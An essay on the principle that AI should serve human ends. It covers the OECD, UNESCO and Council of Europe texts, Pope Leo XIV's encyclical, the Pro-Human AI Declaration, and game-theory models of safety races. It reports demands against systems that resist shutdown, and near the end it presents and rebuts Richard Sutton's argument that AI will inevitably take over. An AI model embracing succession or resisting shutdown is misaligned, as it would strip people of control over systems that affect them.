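# The principle that AI should serve human ends, and whether it holds under competition

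## What the principle says and what presses against it

Under the principle that artificial intelligence (AI) should serve human ends, the technology is a means of supporting people's lives, interests and choices. An AI system that leaves people worse off has failed, however well it works technically. Governments, churches, campaigners and AI companies all endorse some version of this principle. Officials usually speak of "human-centric" AI, meaning AI designed as a tool for people and their well-being. Since 2019 governments have written the idea into two international recommendations and one treaty. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, have put versions of it into their own policies. Because hardly anyone argues against the principle, it is hard to tell what any given supporter has agreed to.

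### Control, benefit and rights

Some people who invoke the principle mean that AI is a tool and that a person must be able to direct it, overrule it and switch it off. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly put it this way. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that AI "must always be under human control". Lawyers and regulators call the practical version human oversight, which requires that a person can understand, override or stop an AI system.

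Others take the principle to mean that AI should benefit people, by making them healthier, richer or better informed. On this reading, it matters little whether a person or a machine makes each decision, so long as people are better off. Companies in a hurry can accept this reading most easily, because delaying a product also delays its benefits.

The rights reading applies to each person individually. Under it, nobody may use an AI system to discriminate against someone, or to decide her case in a way she cannot contest, however much other people gain.

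The three readings often agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a city office receives 10,000 applications for housing benefit a month. It buys software that scores each application and automatically refuses those below a cut-off, with no clerk involved. The head of the office can move the cut-off, reverse any refusal and turn the software off. Waiting times fall from ten weeks to two, and fraud falls as well, which leaves more money for families who qualify. The office controls the software, and most applicants gain. But the software has merged one woman's file with a stranger's, and she gets a refusal with no reasons and no way to appeal. On the rights reading, the office has wronged her, even though the other 9,999 applicants get faster answers.

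Fixing a failure on one reading of the principle can also make things worse on another. If the office writes out reasons and hears appeals, the woman gets her money, but the queue grows again for everyone else. If it makes a clerk sign every refusal, control looks stronger on paper, but a clerk with 300 refusals to sign in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each and will mostly just sign. And if the software makes fewer mistakes than the clerks do, more control can mean less benefit, because a clerk who overrules it on a hunch will on average do harm.

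### The official wordings

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* is the oldest of the three main intergovernmental texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted it on 22 May 2019 and revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. It contains all three readings. The first of its five principles is about "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet". Under the second, those who build and run AI systems should respect human rights and provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human agency and oversight". People harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it. The 2024 revision added the plainest language on control, which covers mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm.

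An OECD recommendation has no legal force. The OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects that governments "will do their best" to carry it out. It has mostly influenced vocabulary. The OECD says the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use the recommendation's definition of an AI system.

UNESCO (2021), the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation's stated aim is to make AI systems "work for the good of humanity", which sounds like the benefit reading, but human dignity and human rights come first in its list of values. The member states took a middle position on control. People may choose to hand decisions to AI systems in limited contexts, as long as humans keep ultimate responsibility, but life-and-death decisions should as a rule not go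 to AI systems. The member states also admitted that their values may conflict in practice, and left these conflicts to "a contextual assessment".

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes this text as committing all 194 member states. That overstates the commitment, since UNESCO recommended only that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". The report also says that UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries on baseline diagnoses and action plans, and that terms such as "fairness" remain open to interpretation. Five years after the text was adopted, the discussion is still about how to begin applying it. UNESCO's deputy head, Asa Regner, told delegates at its ethics forum in Riyadh in September 2026 that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical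 governance* (2026).

Only the Council of Europe's text is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention is almost entirely about rights, and its aim is that activities involving AI be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). States that join must take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy and to ensure oversight. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, they must make sure people have enough information to contest its decisions and an authority to complain to. The woman with the merged file would have a good case, because the convention directly covers public authorities such as her city office.

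She could not use the convention yet. The Council of Europe (2026) presents it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it binds nobody until five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. As of late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so all three required member-state ratifications are still missing. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed the convention, but China has not.

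Governments still produce such texts. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, on AI and human rights, without a vote, as Yuval Shany describes in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

### From principle to requirement

A principle has to go through several steps before it constrains anyone. In the benefits office example, the value is that the office should treat applicants with dignity. A rule turns that value into something a person can keep or break, for instance that every refusal must come with written reasons and a right of appeal. Someone must then be responsible by title for keeping the rule, such as the head of the office, rather than "the city" or "all stakeholders". An outsider must be able to test whether she has kept it, for example an auditor who draws 200 refusals each quarter and counts how many lack reasons.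 The last step is a sanction, such as a court annulling the unexplained refusals or the ministry cutting the city's grant.

A guardrail is a stated limit on how someone builds or uses AI, whether in a company policy, a contract, a law or a treaty. It can fail in several ways. A company may publish values for the sake of its reputation and change nothing in its conduct, which critics call ethics washing. If nobody in particular is responsible for following a rule, everyone can agree that something went wrong without anyone being at fault. If there is no test for compliance, the company judges itself. Without a sanction, a public breach may lead only to embarrassment, though that can be expensive for a firm that relies on its customers' trust.

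The official texts stop at different points.

| Step | OECD | UNESCO | Council of Europe (not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Well-being, human rights, oversight | Dignity, human rights, the good of humanity | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law |
| Rule | General, to suit the context | General; states choose their measures | Duty to adopt laws or other measures, including routes of complaint |
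| Duty-holder | Governments and all "AI actors", according to role | Member states, with guidance for everyone else | States that ratify |
| Test | Periodic report to the OECD's own Council | Voluntary readiness assessments | State reports, the first within two years; independent national oversight |
| Sanction | None | None | Between states, negotiation; for individuals, remedies in national law |

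The convention goes furthest, but its gaps are where competition is likely to be fiercest. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. States must address the risks from private companies, but each chooses how. In the declarations reproduced in the Treaty Database, Norway undertakes to apply the convention's principles to companies, the EU says it will do the same through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". Any party can leave with about three months' notice.

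The later steps tend to lag inside companies as well. Firms are adopting new AI capabilities faster than they formalise accountability, internal controls and oversight, according to a study by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation described in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. A company's own policy is also weak because the firm that wrote it is usually both bound by it and responsible for judging compliance, and can rewrite it as soon as it works against the firm's interests.

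### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure often makes the principle hard to keep. This pressure is the expected loss of money, position or security from keeping a limit that rivals do not keep. Because the loss only has to be expected, a company whose managers believe that a rival is about to skip its safety tests is under pressure even if the rival has no such plan.

The most familiar pressure on the principle comes from competition between firms. Suppose two vendors bid to supply the benefits office. One has a policy of never selling a system that refuses people without giving reasons, and the extra work makes its bid 15% more expensive. The other has no such policy and wins. At the next tender, the first vendor quietly leaves the reasons out. This can happen without anyone at the firm changing their mind about dignity. Companies at the frontier have more to lose, since a few months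 of extra testing can drive away customers, investors and researchers.

Governments add to this pressure as customers. In the example, a public body short of money rewarded the vendor without the limit. A government can also want to use AI in ways a company's terms forbid, for example in policing or war, and take its contract to a supplier with looser terms. Unlike other customers, governments also write laws and issue permits, so a company that refuses one may lose more than one sale.

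A government that considers limiting its own companies or armed forces may also fear that a rival state will not accept the limit and will gain an economic or military lead. The convention's exclusions for security and defence are consistent with that fear, though its drafters gave no reasons for them in the text. The fear also puts pressure on companies, because it makes the government a more insistent customer. A company worried about a rival firm can in turn tell its government that regulation would give the lead to a foreign adversary.

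Competition can in principle push the other way. If buyers, staff or the public reward safeguards, rivals may strengthen them one after another, in a race to the top. The OECD Recommendation expresses this hope when it refers to "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". UNESCO's members likewise wrote that attention to ethical concerns should not hamper innovation. Neither text offers evidence for this, and judging when it is likely to be true is a matter for the theory of races.

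### When a guardrail holds

A guardrail holds when its owner keeps to it despite a loss that dropping it would have avoided. The owner is whoever has the power to drop the guardrail, such as a company for its own policy or a legislature for a law.

The definition requires that keeping a promise cost the firm something, and that the firm could have avoided that cost. A firm with no military customers shows little by promising not to work on weapons, because the promise costs it nothing. A company that obeys a statute because it fears a fine is complying with someone else's guardrail. Whether that guardrail holds depends on the legislature, which can keep the law, delay it or weaken it when industry complains. The vendor in the example would meet the definition if it kept its policy, lost the city's contract and still kept the policy at the next tender.

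The test's weak point is that nobody sees what the actor would have done without the guardrail. Perhaps the vendor would have lost on price anyway. A company that delays a model and cites safety may not have had the model ready. The test can also err in the other direction, because a firm that drops a limit may have learned that the limit did no good. Some guardrails may work so well that nobody pushes against them, which leaves no event to observe. Figures for the sacrifice usually come from the party that made it, which has an interest in making it look large.

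Some kinds of evidence narrow the gap. If the owner published the limit, with a date, before the pressure arrived, it cannot have invented the limit to explain a decision it took for other reasons. A named customer who walked away, or a sum in a contract, also helps. The best evidence is a rival in much the same position that had no such limit and took the business. That is the nearest thing to a control group, although two companies always differ in other ways. Where the only evidence is the owner's own account of its motives, one can conclude at most that it kept to the guardrail at an unknown cost.

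## Two statements of the principle: the papal encyclical and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In 2026, two long statements of the principle came from outside government and the AI industry. A coalition of American unions, churches, campaigners and scientists published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. It lists 33 demands and gives hardly any reasons for them. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, followed in May and consists mostly of argument.

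### Dignity and the call to "disarm" AI

In 1891 Pope Leo XIII wrote an encyclical on the condition of industrial workers, which began the Catholic Church's modern teaching on society and the economy. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, treats AI as the comparable upheaval of his time. He starts from human dignity, writing in paragraph 1 that God created human beings and that each generation has the task of protecting the dignity of every person. On this view people do not earn their worth by being productive or clever, so a machine that outperforms them does not reduce it. He concludes in paragraph 12 that society should measure progress by "the dignity of each person and the good of all peoples", which puts him close to the rights reading of the principle. In paragraph 10 he calls the opposite attitude the "Babel syndrome", after the biblical tower. People who have it worship profit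 at the expense of the weak and believe that data and performance can capture a whole person.

This calls for action because AI, in Leo's view, does not serve people by default. In practice, he writes in paragraph 9, technology is never neutral, because the people who design, pay for, regulate and use it all shape its character. When a program ranks job applicants, for example, who gets an interview depends on which past employees its designers counted as successes, how soon its investors wanted it on sale, whether the regulator required a test for bias, and where the employer set the cut-off. An engineer might reply that the program itself is neutral and that any blame belongs to people who misuse it. Leo can accept part of this, since he includes users in his list and grants that technology is not evil in itself. But he adds that the people who design, pay for and regulate a system share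 the responsibility with its users.

In paragraph 5, Leo says who those people are. States used to guide innovation, he writes, but now private and often transnational companies drive it, with more resources than many governments. If he is right about neutrality, their rivalry will shape what they build unless someone prevents it.

His remedy is to "disarm" AI, a term that he applies in paragraph 110 to commercial as well as military rivalry. On 25 May, in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) said that he had chosen a strong word deliberately. He meant freeing AI from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death". He had heard troubling accounts of autonomous weapons, and also of algorithms that deny people healthcare and jobs on the basis of prejudiced data. He said that AI, like nuclear energy, should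 serve everyone. Disarming AI therefore does not mean abolishing it, and he told his audience not to fear it.

The nuclear comparison works up to a point. Rival powers usually disarm together because whoever goes first is exposed, and a company that gives up a profitable but harmful product is exposed in much the same way. But governments own all nuclear warheads, and inspectors can count them. Legislators who agreed with Leo would still have to write a rule without an agreed way to measure how far rivalry has distorted a product, and the companies that would have to disarm also sell useful services built on the same systems.

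The pope would probably accept that, since he writes in paragraph 27 that Catholic social teaching is "not a handbook of principles and norms to be applied". In paragraph 14 he recommends practices such as assessing the human and social impact of a technology, but he doesn't say who is responsible for carrying them out. In paragraph 13 he shares the work of rebuilding society among scientists, entrepreneurs, workers, legislators and several other groups, which is generous but makes it hard to say who has failed if nobody does it.

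### The pope's address to AI scientists

Leo was more specific on 30 October 2026, when he offered five considerations to AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, official Italian text). One was that machines are tools and not persons. He quoted paragraph 99 of the encyclical, where he had written that AI systems have no experiences and no body, and do not feel joy or pain. Leo objected that giving such systems rights or legal personhood, as some people now propose, could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

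Suppose a trading program loses the savings of 2,000 pensioners, and the law counts the program as a person. The pensioners can sue the program, which owns nothing, while the firm that ran it denies responsibility. This objection to legal personhood doesn't depend on whether the program can feel anything.

He also insisted that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force stay under effective human control, citing paragraphs 198 to 200, and he urged states to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. On competition, he said that people who see AI development only as a race to win may look only at the finish line and forget those left behind. He preferred a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. A developer that took this literally would hold back its strongest model until it understood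 the model better, and would lose customers to a rival that did not wait.

Leo considered the need for institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge. He said people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack international institutions to put them into practice. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), he asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, with remedies for people who suffer harm. The official texts mostly leave out these later steps, the test and the sanction.

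Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said something similar at the launch of the encyclical in May. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), an article from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB), reports his view that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, so computer scientists cannot set the ethical limits alone. "We need informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing," he said. Olah knows these pressures at first hand, so his remark carries some weight, but Anthropic gave up nothing by it and may have improved its reputation.

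### The declaration and its backers

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the declaration and was later one of the two organisers of the October meeting. Its chairman, the physicist Max Tegmark, attended the meeting. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had both signed the declaration. Tegmark has since praised the Vatican's leadership, according to the title of Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. The campaigners and the Vatican were working together by autumn, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions.

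*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 March 2026, is dated 26–28 January, when a gathering was held in New Orleans. In its preamble, the declaration accuses companies of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. It responds with a "simple conviction" that AI should serve humanity and not the reverse.

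The coalition is unusually broad. The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), names among its supporters the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. The list of endorsers on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. But it includes a travel website and a river club too, and several organisations appear twice, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much the support matters.

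No leading AI developer is among the signatory organisations. Those that signed are mostly asking others to accept limits, as campaigners normally do, so their signatures are not evidence that a limit would hold. They also committed only to "the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, a signatory, added a note that some provisions on liability and competitive markets would need more work before they could become policy.

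A demand could become law nearly as written if it sets a rule and a court could judge whether an identifiable person or organization had complied. Roughly half the declaration meets this standard. The table gives examples from each of its five parts.

| Part | Number of principles | Could be law, with definitions added | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | An off-switch; a conditional ban on superintelligence; no systems designed to resist shutdown | Humanity stays in control |
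| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies | Shared prosperity; "authentic value"; open options for the future |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI content | AI does not supplant family, friendship or faith |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights to see, correct and delete personal data | AI empowers its users and does not enfeeble them |
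| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Developer liability; criminal penalties for some executives | No undue company influence over the rules |

The Pro-Human AI Declaration's easiest demand to enact is the off-switch, which would let human operators shut down powerful AI systems promptly. A legislature would have to define "powerful," perhaps by the amount of computing used to train a system, and replace "promptly" with a number of seconds. An inspector could then order a test. Installing the switch would cost a company little, but an operator who shuts down a system that runs a warehouse or a bank's payments loses money by the minute, and may hesitate while a competitor's system is still running.

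The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". Governments similarly forbid the sale of a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence from trials. But drug laws name the regulator, while the declaration doesn't specify who would certify that scientists agree, or whether an opinion poll would count as buy-in. It also doesn't define superintelligence, which matters because a ban on development has to stop a company before the finished system exists. A legislature could fill those gaps by giving one agency the power to license large training runs and requiring a vote in parliament before the first licence. None of the declaration's 33 principles covers the case of a country that bans superintelligence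 while a rival country builds it.

The aims are harder to turn into law. It is easy to agree that AI should not supplant friendship, but a court could not decide whether a chatbot with five million users had done so. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also turns this worry into a testing rule, which would be easier to enforce. It calls for companies to check chatbots before release for increased suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness among users, as drug makers check for side effects.

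### Grounds that need no theology

Bannon and Rice presumably signed for different reasons. Many of the signatories do not share Leo's belief that God made people in his image, but they can reach many of the same conclusions from secular premises.

The version nearest to Leo's own is Immanuel Kant's rule, from 1785, that one must treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Leo comes very close to it in paragraph 10, where he warns of a future that "reduces the other to a means". The word "merely" is important because using someone as a means can be acceptable. A bus passenger uses the driver as a means of getting to work, but the driver has agreed to this for pay and can resign. A companion app, however, might tell a lonely man it will be sad if he logs off, because its maker has found that this keeps subscribers. He cannot agree to that treatment,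 since it works only while he does not see its purpose. The maker is using him merely as a means, even if he enjoys the conversation. Several of the declaration's demands, such as the ban on causing compulsive use through manipulation, make sense as applications of Kant's rule.

Kant based this status on the ability to reason and set one's own goals, not on being human. This is awkward for anyone who wants to put human ends first, because a machine that could do both in the full sense would qualify. A newborn baby would qualify only with some extra argument, which Leo's basis for the status does not require.

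Human rights give people a shared ground even when they disagree about the philosophy. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 opens by stating that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, but does not explain why. Jacques Maritain, a French philosopher who took part in UNESCO's preparatory inquiry, liked to report that the contributors agreed on the rights on condition that nobody asked them for reasons. The signatories of 2026 are in much the same position. Courts can also enforce rights, at least in some countries. But rights mainly bind states, so they bind a company only when a state passes the necessary law. They are also better suited to condemning a definite wrong to a definite person than to deciding whether anybody should build superintelligence.

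Democratic consent answers that last question better. If a few companies take a risk on everyone's behalf, everyone should have a say. The drafters want decisions about AI's role in work and civic life to have democratic support, and they offer evidence that they have such support themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on 19–20 February by showing them pairs of opposing statements. Hardin reports that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and the declaration's website reports 69% support for prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe.

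With a sample that size, the margin of error is only about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the majorities on these questions. But the institute commissioned the poll to test its own principles while it was spending up to $8 million on advertising for AI rules. All the respondents were American, although a superintelligence would affect people everywhere. They also did not have to give anything up to say they preferred control to speed. Rights are needed as well as consent, because a majority could vote for software that saves it money by treating a minority unfairly.

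### Whose ends count

The phrase "human ends" suggests that humans share a common set of ends, but their ends can conflict. Suppose a man going through a divorce asks an AI legal assistant how to hide his savings from his wife. He wants a plan that works, the developer wants him to renew his subscription, the state wants him to disclose his assets to the court, and his wife, who has never used the product, wants her share. Whatever the assistant does will serve some human's ends. Even a company that thinks only of revenue serves the ends of its shareholders. Critics can fairly say that a principle compatible with all of this gives no guidance.

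One reply is that the principle rules out some answers, even though it does not rank all the others. Under Kant's rule or a list of rights, the man's wishes cannot justify cheating his wife. The Pro-Human AI Declaration gives a more exact answer for professional work. Under it, AI systems that do the work of lawyers, doctors, therapists or financial advisers should meet the existing duties of those professions, including loyalty to the client, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reporting of certain harms. A good divorce lawyer argues hard for her client but refuses to hide his money, and an AI assistant can strike the same balance, which her profession worked out long ago.

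No profession has worked out such rules for a general-purpose chatbot, which may write a school essay and a tax return within the same hour. Professional duties also don't settle what to do when the customer is a government with its own idea of what humanity needs. Leo offers a partial way to decide between conflicting interests in paragraph 14, where his standards include the "preferential option for the poor", the Catholic teaching that the interests of the worst-off have a special claim. That would help the applicant for housing benefit against the city that wants a cheaper system, but it would not settle a dispute between two states that each claim to speak for their poor.

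The objection is sound against the slogan but weaker against the principle once people add rules about who owes what to whom.

### Animals and AI systems

Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, and Yip Fai Tse object to the word "human". In *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022), they pointed out that AI already affects animals, for example through software that runs factory farms and self-driving cars that may hit them, but that people who write about AI ethics rarely mention this. Singer has long argued that any being's suffering matters as much as the equal suffering of a human, and that species is no better a reason for ignoring pain than race or sex.

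The objection is hard to dismiss. A farmer might buy a system that monitors hens so closely that he can keep a tenth more of them in each barn without more of them dying. He could switch it off whenever he liked, eggs would get cheaper, and nobody's rights would be violated. The system would satisfy all three readings of the principle, but the hens would be worse off.

Defenders sometimes answer that people care about animals, so animal welfare is one of the human ends that AI should serve. The OECD's principles mention the planet, and Leo lists "care for our common home" among the standards in paragraph 14. On this view, AI should protect hens only as far as people care about them, and most people who buy cheap eggs do not care very much.

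A better answer separates the question of who should direct AI from the question of whose interests count, which the slogan treats as one. People should direct AI, because only people can be held responsible for what it does, but they may have duties to hens as well as to each other. Singer and Tse could accept this position, and so could a defender of human oversight, because it keeps people in control without claiming that only human ends matter.

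The same separation helps with AI systems, though less comfortably. Leo's claim in paragraph 99 that they have no experience is probably true of the systems of 2026, but nobody has a reliable test for experience, and the claim doesn't settle what future systems will be like. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise morally significant in the near future. If some are, a rule that AI exists only for people's benefit might permit cruelty to them.

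Leo's argument about responsibility still holds, because it is only an argument against legal personhood. Limited companies are legal persons even though they have no feelings, and victims of their wrongdoing have long complained about faceless entities. Many countries protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons. A state could likewise protect an AI system from mistreatment and still hold its owner liable for everything it did.

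The Pro-Human AI Declaration rules out legal personhood for AI and adds that companies should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". The addition concedes that a machine might deserve personhood, and avoids the conflict by asking that nobody build such a machine. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza had earlier made a similar proposal, that developers avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. The case for caution is that granting rights to machines that feel nothing would give away human control for no benefit, while denying rights to machines that do suffer may wrong a very large number of beings, since software is easy to copy.

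However, a designer who wanted to obey the clause would need to know which features make a system deserve personhood, and researchers disagree about that. She would also face pressure from competitors, because AI companions that seem to have feelings may well sell better. If someone built a system that deserved personhood anyway, the first half of the clause would still deny it legal personhood, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration offers no answer for that case.

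### Those who welcome succession

Some people reject the principle outright. The declaration mentions "an influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. The institute's PDF links to *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected people and machines to merge. Altering people is different from replacing them, because a patient who chooses a brain implant has consented to it and still exists afterwards. Leo distrusts even the ambition to alter people, and in paragraph 12 of the encyclical he warns against the hope that technology will free people from all weakness. But a person can want a cure for ageing and still object to replacing humanity.

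Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward, has put the case for succession by AI most plainly. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he made a four-step argument: no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton concluded that digital intelligence, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably take over. He was fairly cheerful about this, describing designed beings as a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He thought people could choose to regard them as offspring and take pride in them.

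Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Everyone now alive will die, and nobody takes this as a reason to welcome murder. For succession to be good, the successors' lives would at least have to be worth something to them. Sutton's argument is about intelligence, and a highly intelligent system with no experiences would not enjoy the universe it inherited. The comparison with children is also weak, because parents usually choose to have children and do not expect to be displaced by force, whereas most people have never agreed to have successors of this kind. Replacing them for the sake of cosmic progress would treat them merely as a means.

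An admirer of Sutton can make the case harder to answer. If the successors are conscious, kinder than we are and much happier, preferring humans can look like simple prejudice, and Singer's argument about species seems to support the machines. The English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, in which well-meaning aliens conclude that the world would be better without humans. He thought a person who heard this was entitled to ask which side her fellow humans were on. In his view, there is no cosmic point of view from which humans have to justify their survival, and loyalty to one's own kind is not automatically like racism. Readers who think morality must be impartial will find this unsatisfying. They can still object to the method, since someone who cares equally about all conscious beings has to count the eight billion people already here.

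Sutton's prediction needs a separate answer. His fourth step is doubtful as it stands, because the most intelligent people do not generally run the world. Power depends on property, law and armed force, and people could refuse to hand these over to machines, but they would have to refuse together. If one bank, ministry or army does better by giving an AI system more authority, its rivals have a reason to follow, even if each would have preferred that nobody began. Much therefore depends on his first step, a claim about coordination, and on whether competitors can keep to a limit they would all welcome.

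## Why competition can reduce safety: models and experiments

Two competing firms can both drop a safety measure even though each wants to keep it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens.

### An example with invented figures

Two AI firms are about to launch rival products. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a guardrail, such as a three-month safety test before release. The firm that wins the market earns 100. If there is a disaster, neither firm earns the prize and each loses 100. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both firms keep the test, 12% if one drops it and 22% if both do. If only one firm drops the test, it reaches the market sooner and wins 80% of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win.

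If both keep the test, each has a 50% chance of winning 100 but collects only in the 98% of cases without a disaster. Its expected winnings are therefore 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. Subtracting the expected disaster loss of 2 leaves 47. The same calculation gives the other results.

| | Firm B keeps the test | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps the test | A 47, B 47 | A 5.6, B 58.4 |
| Firm A drops it | A 58.4, B 5.6 | A 17, B 17 |

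Firm A's managers can't see what B will do, but A gains 11.4 by dropping the test whether or not B keeps it. B's managers reason the same way, so both firms drop the test and expect 17 each when they could have had 47. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by defecting although all would be better off if none did. A race to the bottom occurs when rivals weaken their safeguards one after another for this reason.

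The table does not include harm to the public. If a disaster also ruined customers or bystanders, dropping the test would be far worse for society, but neither firm's decision would change.

Dropping the test adds 21.4 to a firm's expected winnings, but it also adds ten percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which the firm loses 100. The firm therefore gains 11.4 on average, and a certain penalty of more than that would reverse its choice. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 22.8, which is one reason the size of fines in AI laws matters. The choice would also reverse if each firm lost more than 214 in a disaster, because a tenth of 214 is 21.4.

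Customers could have the same effect. If enough of them preferred tested products that a developer who alone dropped the test won less than 67% of the time, keeping the test would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and a race to the top could begin. The OECD's hope that trustworthiness will become a selling point therefore depends on buyers who notice safeguards and will wait for them. That is plausible for a hospital buying diagnostic software, but less so for people choosing a free chatbot.

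Promises are less effective. A firm that unilaterally commits to keeping the test gives up 11.4, whether or not its rival keeps it too. A conditional commitment, to keep the test as long as the rival does, could raise both firms from 17 to 47. But each would have to be able to check on the other, because a firm that secretly dropped the test could expect 58.4.

The prospect of a larger disaster does not always deter a firm from launching. In the example, each firm's restraint lowers the risk by ten points. Suppose instead that A's managers are sure B will launch an equally dangerous product the same week if they wait. The risk is then the same whatever A does, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect A's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this case. Two players race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental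 work that people can. The leader takes nearly the whole prize and an accident ruins both, so under some conditions they deploy even though they expect a loss.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that waiting changes nothing. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race has started, and restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster outweighs the value of the lead. He proposes making the firm that deploys pay for the damage and giving the loser a share of the prize. He admits that no court could collect after a disaster that ended civilisation, but argues that the threat of liability would still deter firms beforehand. However, a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so very large liabilities may deter less than they appear to.

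### Rivals, hostility and information

Real firms can weaken a safeguard a little at a time, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

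A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

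With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity is halved, two teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. These figures depend on a scale that nobody could measure in a real industry, so they are informative only in showing that risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

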